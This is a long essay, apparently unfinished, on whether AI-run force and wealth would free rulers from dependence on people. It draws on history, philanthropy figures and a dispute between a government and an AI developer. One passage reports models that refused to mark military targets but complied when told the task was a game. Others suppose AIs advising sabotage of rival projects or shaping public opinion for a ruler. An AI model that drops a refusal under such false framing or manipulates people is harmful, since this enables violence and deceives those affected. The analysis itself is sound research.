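Neglect is also much safer for isolated peoples than for the rest of us. The Sentinelese hunt, fish and gather their own food, so they lose nothing if India ignores them. A city of ten million needs farmland, water and electricity from outside. If machines took over its residents' jobs and a ruler controlled the fields and power stations, the residents could starve even if he wanted nothing from them and wished them no harm. To keep them alive, he would have to decide to keep supplying them and to set aside enough land for it,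 even though his machines could use that land for something else.

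## The need for people willing to kill

Rulers who wanted people killed have always needed others to do it, and those others could in principle refuse. According to the dependence view, this possibility of refusal is one of the main restraints that AI would remove. However, the authorities in California and Queensland had little trouble finding men who would shoot Native and Aboriginal people. How much losing this restraint would matter depends on how often people have refused to kill and whether their refusals saved anyone.

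### The policemen at Józefów

On 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp told the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, to round up the Jews of Józefów, send the men of working age to a labor camp, and shoot everyone else. Trapp was visibly distressed and made the unusual offer that any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out.

The historian Christopher Browning reconstructs that day in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mainly from statements that 210 of the men gave to West German investigators in the 1960s. About a dozen of nearly 500 men took the offer. The battalion shot around 1,500 people.

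More men dropped out once the shooting had started. Some asked their sergeants for other duties, and others hid or deliberately missed. Browning estimates that 10–20% of those assigned to the firing squads got out of it, so at least 80% kept shooting. They were mostly middle-aged workers from Hamburg and had not been chosen for their zeal. Trapp protected those who stepped out. Browning adds that in decades of postwar trials, defense lawyers never documented a case of a German being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

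Browning puts most weight on conformity and deference to authority. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and looked weak to them. Daniel Goldhagen studied the same records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that most of the men killed because they believed it was right. He argued that hatred of Jews, and a wish to be rid of them altogether, had long been part of German culture. He pointed to the men's gratuitous cruelty and the photographs they took as souvenirs. He distrusted their later claims of reluctance because the men had legal reasons to make such claims. Browning replied that people from other countries joined in the killing, and that Germans also killed enormous numbers of Poles and Soviet prisoners.

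Few of the men at Józefów refused to kill, although they could have done so safely. If Browning's explanation is right, a ruler can find killers in almost any group of men. Goldhagen's explanation implies that the ruler needs men who already hate the victims, so refusal could be a stronger restraint in places without such hatred.

### Milgram's experiments

In the early 1960s the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far ordinary Americans would obey an order to hurt someone. He told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The other man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men went up to the maximum of 450 volts.

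The share varied widely with the setting. It fell to 30% when the volunteer had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate, and to about 20% when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. When two other supposed volunteers refused first, only 10% went to the end. One person's refusal makes the next one easier, so Trapp's offer may have had so little effect because most of the men saw nearly everyone around them stay in line.

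Later researchers have found problems with the headline figure. The psychologist Gina Perry listened to the recordings for her book *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012) and found that the experimenter often pressed people well beyond his script. In 2020 she and her colleagues reanalyzed records from Milgram's archive and reported that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Jerry Burger repeated the experiment in 2009 but ended it at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point 70% were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version.

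People do obey, then, but 65% is probably too high an estimate of how many would knowingly torture a stranger on request. This criticism doesn't apply to Józefów, where the policemen knew the people in front of them were dying.

### How the strain on the shooters changed the killing

Even men who kept shooting often found it hard to bear. Battalion 101 came back from Józefów angry and shaken, and drank heavily. Its officers changed the work so that in most later operations the policemen forced people onto trains, or auxiliaries recruited in the occupied Soviet territories did much of the shooting.

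The same complaint had already reached the top of the SS, the organization that ran the genocide. In August 1941 its head, Heinrich Himmler, watched a mass shooting near Minsk. The SS general Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, who was there, said he told Himmler that the shooters' nerves were finished for the rest of their lives. Himmler asked for a method that would be easier on his men, and within months the SS was killing people with exhaust gas in sealed vans. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, later wrote that the use of gas relieved him because he had dreaded the shootings.

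The Nazis had other reasons to adopt gas besides the strain on the shooters. They had been gassing disabled patients since early 1940, so they already had the staff and the technique, and gas chambers were easier to hide than shootings. Shootings still continued throughout the war and killed about two million Jews. The shooters' distress influenced how the regime killed people, but there is little sign that it reduced the number killed. It gave the regime a reason to find methods that needed fewer killers and kept them further from their victims. Automated weapons would need far fewer killers and keep them much further away.

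### Armies facing their own crowds

Refusal to use force has worked better when the targets were demonstrators. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some of the militiamen had failed to report for duty. But local party officials had also joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm, and the leadership in Berlin gave no clear instruction. The local commanders pulled their men back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

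In January 2011, Tunisia's army declined to fight for President Ben Ali, and he fled the country. News spread at the time that the head of the army, General Rachid Ammar, had refused Ben Ali's order to fire on protesters, but later accounts dispute whether Ben Ali ever gave that order. The police, who had benefited from his rule, had already killed many protesters. Ben Ali had kept the army small and poor, so its generals had less to lose if he fell.

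One general's refusal did little to hinder the Chinese government in 1989 because it had other generals. In May, crowds in Beijing blocked the first troops sent to clear Tiananmen Square, and the soldiers turned back. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into the city. The leadership replaced Xu, who later went to prison, and brought in units from many parts of the country. When it tried again on the night of 3 June, the soldiers, including Xu's old army, shot their way through. Estimates of the dead run from several hundred to several thousand.

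*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. In an earlier article with the same title, Chenoweth and Stephan reported that a nonviolent campaign was 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. This is presumably a ratio of odds, because no probability above about 2% can rise 46-fold. For example, if 40% of campaigns without defections succeeded, odds 46 times as high would mean that about 97% of campaigns with defections succeeded.

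That is a huge difference, but defections don't necessarily cause all of it. As in Singh's account of coups, soldiers avoid the losing side. They may abandon a government because they can see it is about to fall, so some of these campaigns would have won anyway. Still, a government has much less to fear from a crowd if its soldiers will keep shooting no matter who they expect to win.

### Whose lives soldiers refuse to take

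Soldiers and police have refused more often, or at least more effectively, when ordered to act against their own people. Browning describes a policeman at Józefów who took part in one round of shootings, then talked to the mother and daughter assigned to him for the next. He decided to stop after learning that they were Germans from Kassel, though the other victims were just as defenseless.

Rulers have long understood this and used outsiders to do the killing. Queensland's Native Police recruited troopers from distant districts. When Bahrain's Sunni monarchy faced a mostly Shia uprising in 2011, it had already filled its security forces with Sunnis from abroad, many from Pakistan.

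Sympathy may not explain the whole pattern. A conscript in Leipzig could also expect that, if he fired, he would go on living among the people he had shot at and perhaps answer to their government, whereas nobody in Battalion 101 expected to answer to the Jews of Józefów. Beijing shows that soldiers can kill their fellow citizens too, and these are famous cases rather than a representative sample. But if the pattern holds, a ruler's own citizens would lose the most protection when forces are automated, because foreigners and despised minorities have never had much.

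### What automated forces would remove

Soldiers who fail to prevent a massacre of outsiders can still help to end and expose it, as some did at My Lai in Vietnam. On 16 March 1968, American troops killed between 347 and 504 villagers there. A few soldiers refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and some of the villagers, had those villagers flown to safety and reported what he had seen, which helped end the killing. The army covered up the massacre for a year, until Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about it from men who were there, wrote to Congress and the Pentagon. Other soldiers then testified, though a court convicted only one officer.

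A ruler whose forces were loyal to him alone would not have to worry about someone like Thompson or Ridenhour, or spend two weeks finding units that would shoot, as China's leaders did. Forethought adds that AI could develop the weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle, so a secret force could stay secret for longer. Nobody could question its members twenty years later, as investigators questioned the men of Battalion 101. Machines may record far more than people remember, but the ruler would own the recordings and could delete them.

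Some killing would stop as well. Many of the soldiers at My Lai had lost friends to mines and wanted revenge, and soldiers elsewhere have killed civilians out of panic or, in some cases, sadism. A reliable machine would do none of this unless someone had ordered or designed it to. Automated forces would therefore make it easier for rulers to carry out the killing they want, while reducing the rest.

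### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Developers could in principle build the refusal back in. O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, should obey their users only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and they argue that a government staffed by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny. The proposal has three parts:

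1. The law would place duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as the duties it places on people.
2. In high-stakes settings such as government, developers would have to train agents to keep to core parts of constitutional and criminal law.
3. An agent would refuse an order that broke those laws, whoever gave it.

One alternative is to punish whoever gives the order. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that legal immunity often protects officials and the state, so this would be weakest where governments are involved. Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. Current models can read statutes and look up cases themselves, so a model could in principle apply the law as written and consult a lawyer when it was unclear. A shorter essay, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), says that governments should verify that agents obey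 the law before giving them any power.

If AI could be reliably designed to refuse orders to kill, it could do better than human conscience has. Nearly every policeman at Józefów stayed in line, whereas every copy of a well-designed AI would refuse. But because the copies share a design, a flaw in it would make them all fail.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, questions both the legal and the technical foundations of the idea. Some recent evidence on the technical side comes from the evaluation firm Vals AI, which showed leading models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to mark the military targets. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, most models did so, and those that had refused often complied once the researchers told them it was a video game. Marking targets in an image is very different from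 firing a missile. But a soldier can usually tell whether he is in a game, while a model has only the information its operators give it, so a ruler who could deceive a model might not need to remove its tendency to refuse.

What a law-following AI would refuse to do also depends on what its makers count as law. Murder remained a crime in the German penal code throughout the Nazi period, and West German courts later used it to convict several men of Battalion 101. A machine that followed the code would have refused to shoot at Józefów, but one whose makers treated Hitler's orders as law, as many German jurists did, would have fired. Once a ruler's power is secure, he can rewrite the law or have the machines retrained, so law-following AI is most useful during the transition, when it could refuse to help someone take power illegally.

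### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Rulers may never accept such machines. Forethought argues that even leaders with no thought of a coup have a reason to want AI that puts their orders first, because it would serve their immediate interests and goals. It imagines a popular president who demands AI agents with only minimal legal checks and pushes ahead while officials resign in protest. A dispute that began in 2026 gives some evidence of how a real government reacts to AI with limits set by its supplier.

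The US military was using Anthropic's model, Claude, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that its contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department would now deal only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", which Amodei refused to do on 26 February.

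He didn't rule out autonomous weapons permanently, but he wrote that current AI was too unreliable to run them and that, without proper oversight, they couldn't be trusted to show the judgment that professional troops show every day. He had gone further in an earlier interview, saying that constitutional protections depend on the idea that soldiers would disobey illegal orders, and that a swarm of autonomous drones would not provide that protection.

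According to Amodei, the department threatened to drop Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company remove its limits. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. In March the department formally applied the label, which lets it bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

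The Pentagon sees the limits as broader than Amodei does. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's people "don't want to do the things that we need them to do". Fortune (2026) had also reported in February that Anthropic banned lethal uses of its technology. The obvious democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

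The government had applied the label under two laws, and the courts split. In August a federal judge in California found one designation invalid and an unconstitutional punishment for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would design the model not to do work the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

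Seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to this label. The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant one.

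The dispute supports the objection only in part. The Pentagon demanded every *lawful* use, which a law-following system would allow, and rejected a private company's further limits. But a law-following system would sometimes refuse an order that the government considered legal, and the appeals court's reasoning could apply to that refusal too. A soldier who thinks an order is illegal decides for himself whether to obey it, at his own risk. With AI, whoever trains the model makes that decision in advance for every copy, and governments will want to make it themselves.

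Anthropic's refusal caused some delay. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks failed. But by September, officials expected to move all classified work to other systems by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The company was in much the same position as General Xu, because the government could turn to someone else. A legal requirement on every supplier would remove that option, but the government would have to accept the requirement while courts and legislators could still hold it to the law.

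## Whether abundance would make rulers generous

A ruler whose machines did all the work would keep a city alive only if he cared enough about its residents to give up the resources they needed. Herd expects that sacrifice to become trivial. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence could make everyone richer than any past king just by asking it to, and Herd wonders how many galaxies one person could enjoy alone. By this argument, even a very selfish ruler would be generous if he cared slightly about other people.

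### How far a little goodwill goes

Suppose a ruler divides each year's output between himself and everyone else so as to maximize

(1 − *a*) log(own spending) + *a* log(spending on others),

where *a* is the weight he puts on other people. The logarithm means that every doubling of spending is worth the same to him, so an extra dollar matters less the more he already spends. He does best when the last dollar he spends on himself is worth as much to him as the last dollar he spends on others:

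(1 − *a*) / own spending = *a* / spending on others.

Others therefore receive a share *a* of output, however large output is.

Suppose *a* is 0.001. This ruler is extremely selfish, since a 1% rise in his own spending is worth 999 times as much to him as a 1% rise in everyone else's. The world now produces roughly $120 trillion a year. If he owned all of it, he would give away 0.1%, or $120 billion. That is about $14 per person, and anyone who relied on him would starve. If machines raised output a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings, the same 0.1% would equal everything the world produces today, or a little over $14,000 per person per year.

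Most people now live on less than that, but it is about a sixth of what the United States produces per person. To bring everyone up to the American level, the ruler would need to put a weight of about 0.006 on others, or output would have to grow 6,000-fold. The gift per person would also shrink if the population grew.

This result depends largely on the logarithm. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this ruler would find it unbearable to leave others with nothing, no matter how little he cared about them. Real rulers may be willing to do so.

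### Projects, rank and ill will

People can only use so much food or so many palaces, but a ruler might want as many temples, as many settled planets or as much scientific computing as possible, and value the millionth temple as much as the first. Suppose his satisfaction from such projects rises in proportion to his spending on them, while he still values spending on others logarithmically. If he gives away $120 billion a year at today's level of output, he will still give away $120 billion a year when output is a thousand times larger. Everyone else will get $14 each a year, and he will spend all the additional output on his projects.

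The gift can also fall to zero. If the ruler's satisfaction from other people's welfare rises in direct proportion to spending, as it does with temples, he will put every dollar wherever it satisfies him most. If temples satisfy him even slightly more per dollar, people get nothing, however rich he is. By the same reasoning, a ruler with an unlimited desire to make people happy would give them everything. How much a ruler gives therefore depends heavily on whether he has a grand project and whether helping people is part of it.

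The ruler might also enjoy being richer than everyone else. We can add a term for this, *r* log(own spending / spending on others), where *r* is the weight he puts on the gap. The share of output that others receive then falls from *a* to *a* − *r*. If *a* is 0.001 and *r* is 0.0004, they get 0.0006 of output. Once *r* reaches 0.001, he no longer wants to give them anything, so a weak desire to be richer than others is enough to cancel weak goodwill.

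But some people who care about rank don't care about the size of the gap. A ruler who only wants to be the richest person alive could give away half of everything and still be billions of times richer than anyone else. A ruler may also want admiration, and Herd thinks most people would rather be remembered as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy.

Abundance also makes cruelty more affordable. A rich enough ruler can make nearly everyone comfortable and still torment the rest, while a poor one may have to choose between feeding his friends and persecuting his enemies. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a ruler who put a weight of 0.001 on punishing a group he hates would spend as much on it as the whole world produces today. Even if Herd is right that most people wish others more good than harm overall, that doesn't help the people a ruler holds a grudge against.

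### Rivals who use up the surplus

All this assumes there is a surplus to share, and cousin_it's main objection is that rival rulers would use it up. He expects the rulers who care least about ordinary people to win, because they spend the least on them.

The strength of this objection depends on how much a small handicap matters. Suppose two rulers start with equal economies, and each economy doubles every year if its ruler reinvests everything. One of them reinvests 99% and gives the rest to the public. After ten years his rival's economy is about 5% larger than his, and after fifty years about 28% larger. A 5% lead seldom decides a war between human armies, but it might decide a contest between AI systems if the side slightly ahead can disable the other before it can respond.

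Herd replies that such a contest would probably be brief, because rulers can't build weapons forever without using them or reaching some settlement. He expects whoever is ahead to sabotage the other AI projects, on the advice of their own AI. He finds only one lasting near-tie fairly plausible, between the United States and China, with nuclear weapons deterring each from sabotaging the other. He also supports some kind of wealth tax while the competition lasts.

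Rivalry between states has usually consumed only part of their output. Military spending took about 2.5% of world output in 2024, but at the peak of the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union each devoted roughly half of their national income or more to the war. Even then, they had to feed their workers and soldiers, which limited war spending in a way that rulers with machine armies wouldn't face.

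Herd may be right that the rivalry would end, but people without wages or land would starve within months if nobody supported them, so even a short rivalry could kill most of them. He also doesn't address cousin_it's point that the winner may be the ruler who gave least, though that ruler might have held back only in order to win and become generous afterwards.

### What millionaires and billionaires give

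Rich people can already help strangers at little cost to themselves. In *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015), the economists Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy studied Dutch bank clients with at least €1 million in their accounts. Each client could share €100 with a low-income stranger. When the stranger had to accept whatever the client offered, the millionaires gave about 71% on average. People in similar experiments usually give less than a third.

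In another version, the stranger could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The millionaires gave less in this version, about 64%. This is hard to reconcile with the dependence view, because they were more generous to people who had no power over them. Perhaps the possibility of rejection made them see the exchange as a negotiation instead of a gift.

For someone with €1 million, €100 is a ten-thousandth of their wealth, so generosity in the experiment cost almost nothing, as it would in Herd's scenario. But the millionaires knew they were taking part in a study, and they were sharing money that the researchers had just given them. We can't infer that they would give away 71%, or even 1%, of their own fortunes.

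Billionaires give away much less of what they own. *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (2026), an article in the Bosnian edition of Forbes, reports that the 400 richest Americans have given at least $366 billion to charity over their lifetimes, or 4.4% of their wealth, down from 5% in 2024. Their combined wealth has grown by about half since then, so their total giving rose considerably even though the share fell slightly. They behave more like the ruler who gives a constant share than the one who spends every extra dollar on temples, but two years is a short time, and donations may lag behind a rising stock market.

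Giving also varies widely around the average. George Soros has given away 74% of his fortune, and he and Warren Buffett account for more than a quarter of the 400's total giving. Over 40% of the 400 have given less than 1% of their fortunes, up from a third in 2024 (ThinkAdvisor, 2024). Forbes estimates that 45 have given nothing or very close to it, although Herd says that people rarely give strangers exactly nothing. A country with many rich donors benefits from the generous few, but people under a single ruler get only what that ruler chooses to give.

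The very richest people do not give the largest shares of their wealth. The 25 biggest American donors have given 14% of their combined fortunes, according to Infobae's *Quiénes son los mayores filántropos de Estados Unidos y cuánto dinero donaron* (2026), and 17 of them have given more than 10%. Among the 12 richest Americans, only Buffett has given more than 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*.

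Billionaires probably intend to give more than these figures show. Forbes leaves out promises and money still in their foundations, and it can't trace every private gift. Many billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of their wealth during their lifetimes or in their wills. But the promise isn't legally binding, and the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, calculated that only 8 of the 22 American signers who had died kept it before their deaths (Fortune, 2025).

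Billionaires also differ from an AI-empowered ruler in ways that make it hard to say which would be more generous. Much of a founder's wealth is company shares, and giving them away can mean losing control of the company to rivals. A ruler with secure power wouldn't have that reason to hold back, but he also wouldn't need the tax deductions and good publicity that billionaires get for their donations.

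### What rich countries give

Foreign aid is a closer match in one respect, because the voters and governments who pay for it mostly don't need the people who receive it. According to the OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries, the main donor governments gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their national income, down from 0.34% the year before. In the early 1960s a smaller group of donors gave about 0.5%. The share has fallen even though donor countries' citizens are now several times richer and can more easily afford to give.

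Foreign aid gives some support to cousin_it's view that history sets an upper limit on human goodness. 80,000 Hours notes that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them an extra dollar a day would cost about $290 billion a year, or 0.44% of donor countries' income, excluding delivery costs. Rich countries haven't made this small sacrifice on top of the aid they already give.

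Aid is an imperfect measure of goodwill. Some of it buys allies or pays for housing refugees in the donor country, so the charitable part is smaller than the total. On the other hand, voters may care about poor foreigners but doubt that the money reaches them. Elected governments also have to put their own citizens before foreigners, a distinction that would not exist for a ruler of the whole world.

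Even this low rate would be enough if it held in a much richer world. A ruler who gave away 0.26% of an economy a thousand times larger than today's would provide about $37,000 per person per year. Present behavior is therefore compatible with Herd's optimism about living standards. But nobody has ever been that rich, and the fall in aid since the 1960s is a reason to doubt that the share would stay the same.

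### Comfort without freedom

A ruler could make people rich and still control how they live. cousin_it imagines one who means well but forces gay people into conversion therapy, or tries to turn everyone into a new kind of person, as the Soviet Union did. The ruler could do either at little expense and without making people poorer.

Herd expects basically good rulers to allow free speech and thought, because controlling what people think seems obviously evil to him. But he also considers a future locked into traditional values fairly good if everyone in it is happy. In the discussion of the debate, he wrote that a ruler could have his AI make everyone think highly of him, and that this needn't do much harm in itself. Many people would disagree. This power would also weaken Herd's test of a good outcome, because a ruler who can make his subjects approve will always have their approval. Only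 the other half of the test would remain, the approval of thoughtful people alive today.

Generosity can become a means of control. One reader of the debate predicted that good rulers wouldn't torture bad people but would give them "incentives" to improve, and would blame them for their misery if they refused. Herd answered that the incentives could all be rewards, with better behavior leading to a more enjoyable life. He also wasn't sure anyone should design incentives to change people. But if the ruler owns everything, withholding a reward can be as severe as a punishment.

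The ruler would also choose who benefits, as Gulf rulers already do when they give citizens benefits that migrants do not get. Sergey Brin, a cofounder of Google, has directed much of his giving to research on Parkinson's disease, which his mother had. It is a good cause, but people with other diseases had no say in the choice. If one person controlled all the money, nobody else could fund the causes he overlooked.

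Even the people an AI-empowered ruler chose to support couldn't count on that support continuing. Foreign aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest drop on record, and the United States accounted for three-quarters of the decline, according to Malay Mail (2026). In June 2026 Fortune reported that Warren Buffett had broken from a "lifetime" pledge to the Gates Foundation. The foundation has other money and poor countries have other donors, but people who depended on a single ruler for food and electricity would have no other source of either.

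The ruler could make his gift hard to take back by giving people their own land, power stations and AI systems that obeyed them instead of him. Abundance makes it easier to give away goods but not to give away power, because a ruler who lets others defend what they own makes his own position less secure. Herd doubts that anyone with secure power would commit to a fixed course, since that would mean giving up freedom. He hopes this will keep rulers open to better values, but it is also a reason to doubt that they would bind themselves to keep a promise.

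## Whether AI advisers would inform rulers or flatter them

A generous ruler can still ruin people if he doesn't know what is happening to them. Herd thinks such ignorance killed far more people under past dictators than malice did, and that a superintelligent adviser would end it. Whether he is right about AI depends partly on why past advisers misled their rulers. An AI need not fear punishment as they did, but it can't make a ruler want to hear the truth.

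### Why dictators are badly informed

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998) how people who fear a ruler hide what they think of him, so he can't tell whether they love him or are only obeying. The chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma* illustrates this with the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing and often entered musical contests. Nobody was likely to tell him he played badly. According to the biographer Suetonius, Nero once fell out of his chariot at Olympia and gave up before the finish, but still received the winner's crown.

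In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, misstating what one wants because of social pressure. It deceives other citizens as well as the ruler. Many people may be willing to protest if enough others do, but none of them knows how many others feel the same way, so a small incident can set off a revolt that surprises everyone. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu was visibly shocked when a crowd that his own officials had assembled jeered during his speech, and he was dead within four days.

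*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) puts the idea into a mathematical model. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 40% chance that a ruler is popular. People always cheer a popular ruler, but they may also cheer an unpopular one out of fear. If they cheer an unpopular ruler only 10% of the time, cheering raises the chance that he is popular to 87%. If they are so afraid that they cheer him 90% of the time, it raises the chance only to 43%, so the ruler learns almost nothing from it.

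Wintrobe concluded that the more powerful a dictator is, the more he has to fear. Gehlbach and colleagues disagree, because repression also makes it easier to send out the security forces. In their model, the most repressive rulers send them out whether or not there is a threat, and survive. Moderately repressive rulers are the ones in danger, because they find this too difficult and take the risk that their apparent support is sincere.

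A ruler with a cheap machine army would be like the most repressive rulers in this model. He could stay in power even if he were completely wrong about what people think of him, so he would need honest advice about public opinion less than Ceauşescu did.

Rulers also choose poor advisers on purpose. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Suppose half of all plots against a ruler would succeed, and that a minister who joins a plot gets rich if it succeeds and dies if it fails. A mediocre minister stays loyal because he can't tell which plots are promising, while an able one can tell and joins those that will succeed, betraying the ruler when the danger is greatest. Egorov and Sonin therefore expect dictators, especially weak ones, to prefer mediocre ministers they can trust.

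### False reports in Ryazan and China

The party chief in Herd's example was Alexei Larionov of the Ryazan region, who promised Khrushchev three times as much meat. Khrushchev had announced in 1957 that the Soviet Union would soon produce more meat per person than the United States. Larionov delivered the promised 150,000 tons in 1959 by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, taking animals from villagers, and buying meat in other regions. Khrushchev's government made him a Hero of Socialist Labor. Larionov promised 180,000 tons for 1960, but the region managed only about 30,000, and he is generally thought to have killed himself.

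The same thing happened on a far larger scale in China. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize rapidly and merge farms into giant communes. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), describes how local officials competed to please him by reporting record harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed about 15 tons of wheat per hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tons of rice per hectare, a crop for which Chinese farmers now average about 7.

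All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their 1958 grain harvest, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong). The leadership began to worry about having too much grain. It cut the area sown from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, and raised net grain exports to a record 4.16 million tons while the harvest was falling.

Beijing had few ways to check the reports. It had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. Officials also had good reason to lie, because Mao's party removed the leader of Henan for his caution and Mao promoted enthusiasts.

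### How many of the deaths ignorance explains

The Chinese famine of 1959–1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. Herd's claim holds only if Mao's government let them die mainly because it didn't know about the famine, and Fan and colleagues offer the best evidence that it didn't. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send away, while provincial officials decided how much to return to their own villages. In 1959 provincial officials were already returning more grain where the famine was worse, but Beijing didn't favor the worst-hit provinces in the same way until 1961. Fan and colleagues infer that provincial officials knew about the famine and that Beijing largely didn't.

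But a government that knew about the famine and cared more about factories and exports would have moved the grain the same way. The figures record what Beijing did, but its motives are as hard to infer from them as any other ruler's.

Warnings did reach Mao. According to The Concord Review (2025), a government office sent up a table in April 1959 showing that 25.17 million people in fifteen provinces had no food. Mao asked the provincial leaders to deal with the shortage promptly, but he thought the crisis would last two months and made no effort to relax the state's food policies.

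Mao had also known about starvation earlier. Thomas Bernstein describes in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) how, in late 1958, Mao condemned the practice of working peasants to exhaustion without enough food and recognized that political pressure on officials was a major cause. In July 1959 his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Leap at a party meeting. Mao dismissed him, revived the Leap, and launched a very harsh campaign against doubters.

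By the estimates that Fan and colleagues use, fewer than a million people had died by the end of 1958. Over four million died in 1959, more than ten million in 1960 and about two million in 1961. Most of the deaths therefore came after Mao had seen the warning and punished his most prominent critic. Officials kept sending him false reports, but he was partly responsible for that.

The historian Frank Dikötter goes further in *Key Arguments*, a summary of his book *Mao's Great Famine* (2010). He calls the idea that the state took too much grain by mistake "largely a myth" and says it is at most partly true of autumn 1958. He writes that in March 1959 Mao ordered the party to take up to a third of all grain, far more than before. Other scholars are less certain about what Mao knew. James C. Scott, reviewing histories of the famine in the London Review of Books, notes that the available archives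 leave many questions about Mao's role open.

In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) attribute the famine to a cause that was neither pure ignorance nor malice. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they estimate people needed to survive. The remaining food must therefore have been very unevenly distributed.

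They trace much of this to the quotas, which the government set in advance based on past harvests. Suppose two villages need 80 sacks of grain each to survive. The state expects one to grow 200 sacks and the other 120, and plans to leave each with 100, so it demands 100 from the first and 20 from the second. If both harvests fall by 15%, the first village has 70 sacks left and the second has 82, so people starve in the more fertile village. In reality, death rates were also higher in more productive regions during the famine years, but not in other years.

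Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32–43% of the deaths. They blame the rigid quotas on poor communications, weak administration and political tension. AI could solve the first two. Kasahara attributes 12% of the deaths to grain exports, which were a deliberate choice, even if those who made it underestimated the consequences.

Herd's ratio of ten deaths from mismanagement to one from malice can still look right if only violent deaths count as malice. Dikötter estimates very roughly that 2 to 3 million of at least 45 million victims died by violence, which leaves at least 14 other deaths for each violent one. But he also says that local officials deliberately withheld food from people who spoke out or were too weak to work. Many of the other deaths came from policies that leaders continued after the warnings.

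The Soviet famine of 1932–33 is another doubtful case. Stalin's government stopped hungry peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food, which is hard to explain by ignorance. Herd is probably right that mismanagement killed more people under dictators than direct violence did, but it doesn't follow that most of the victims would have lived if their rulers had been better informed.

### What an honest machine could do

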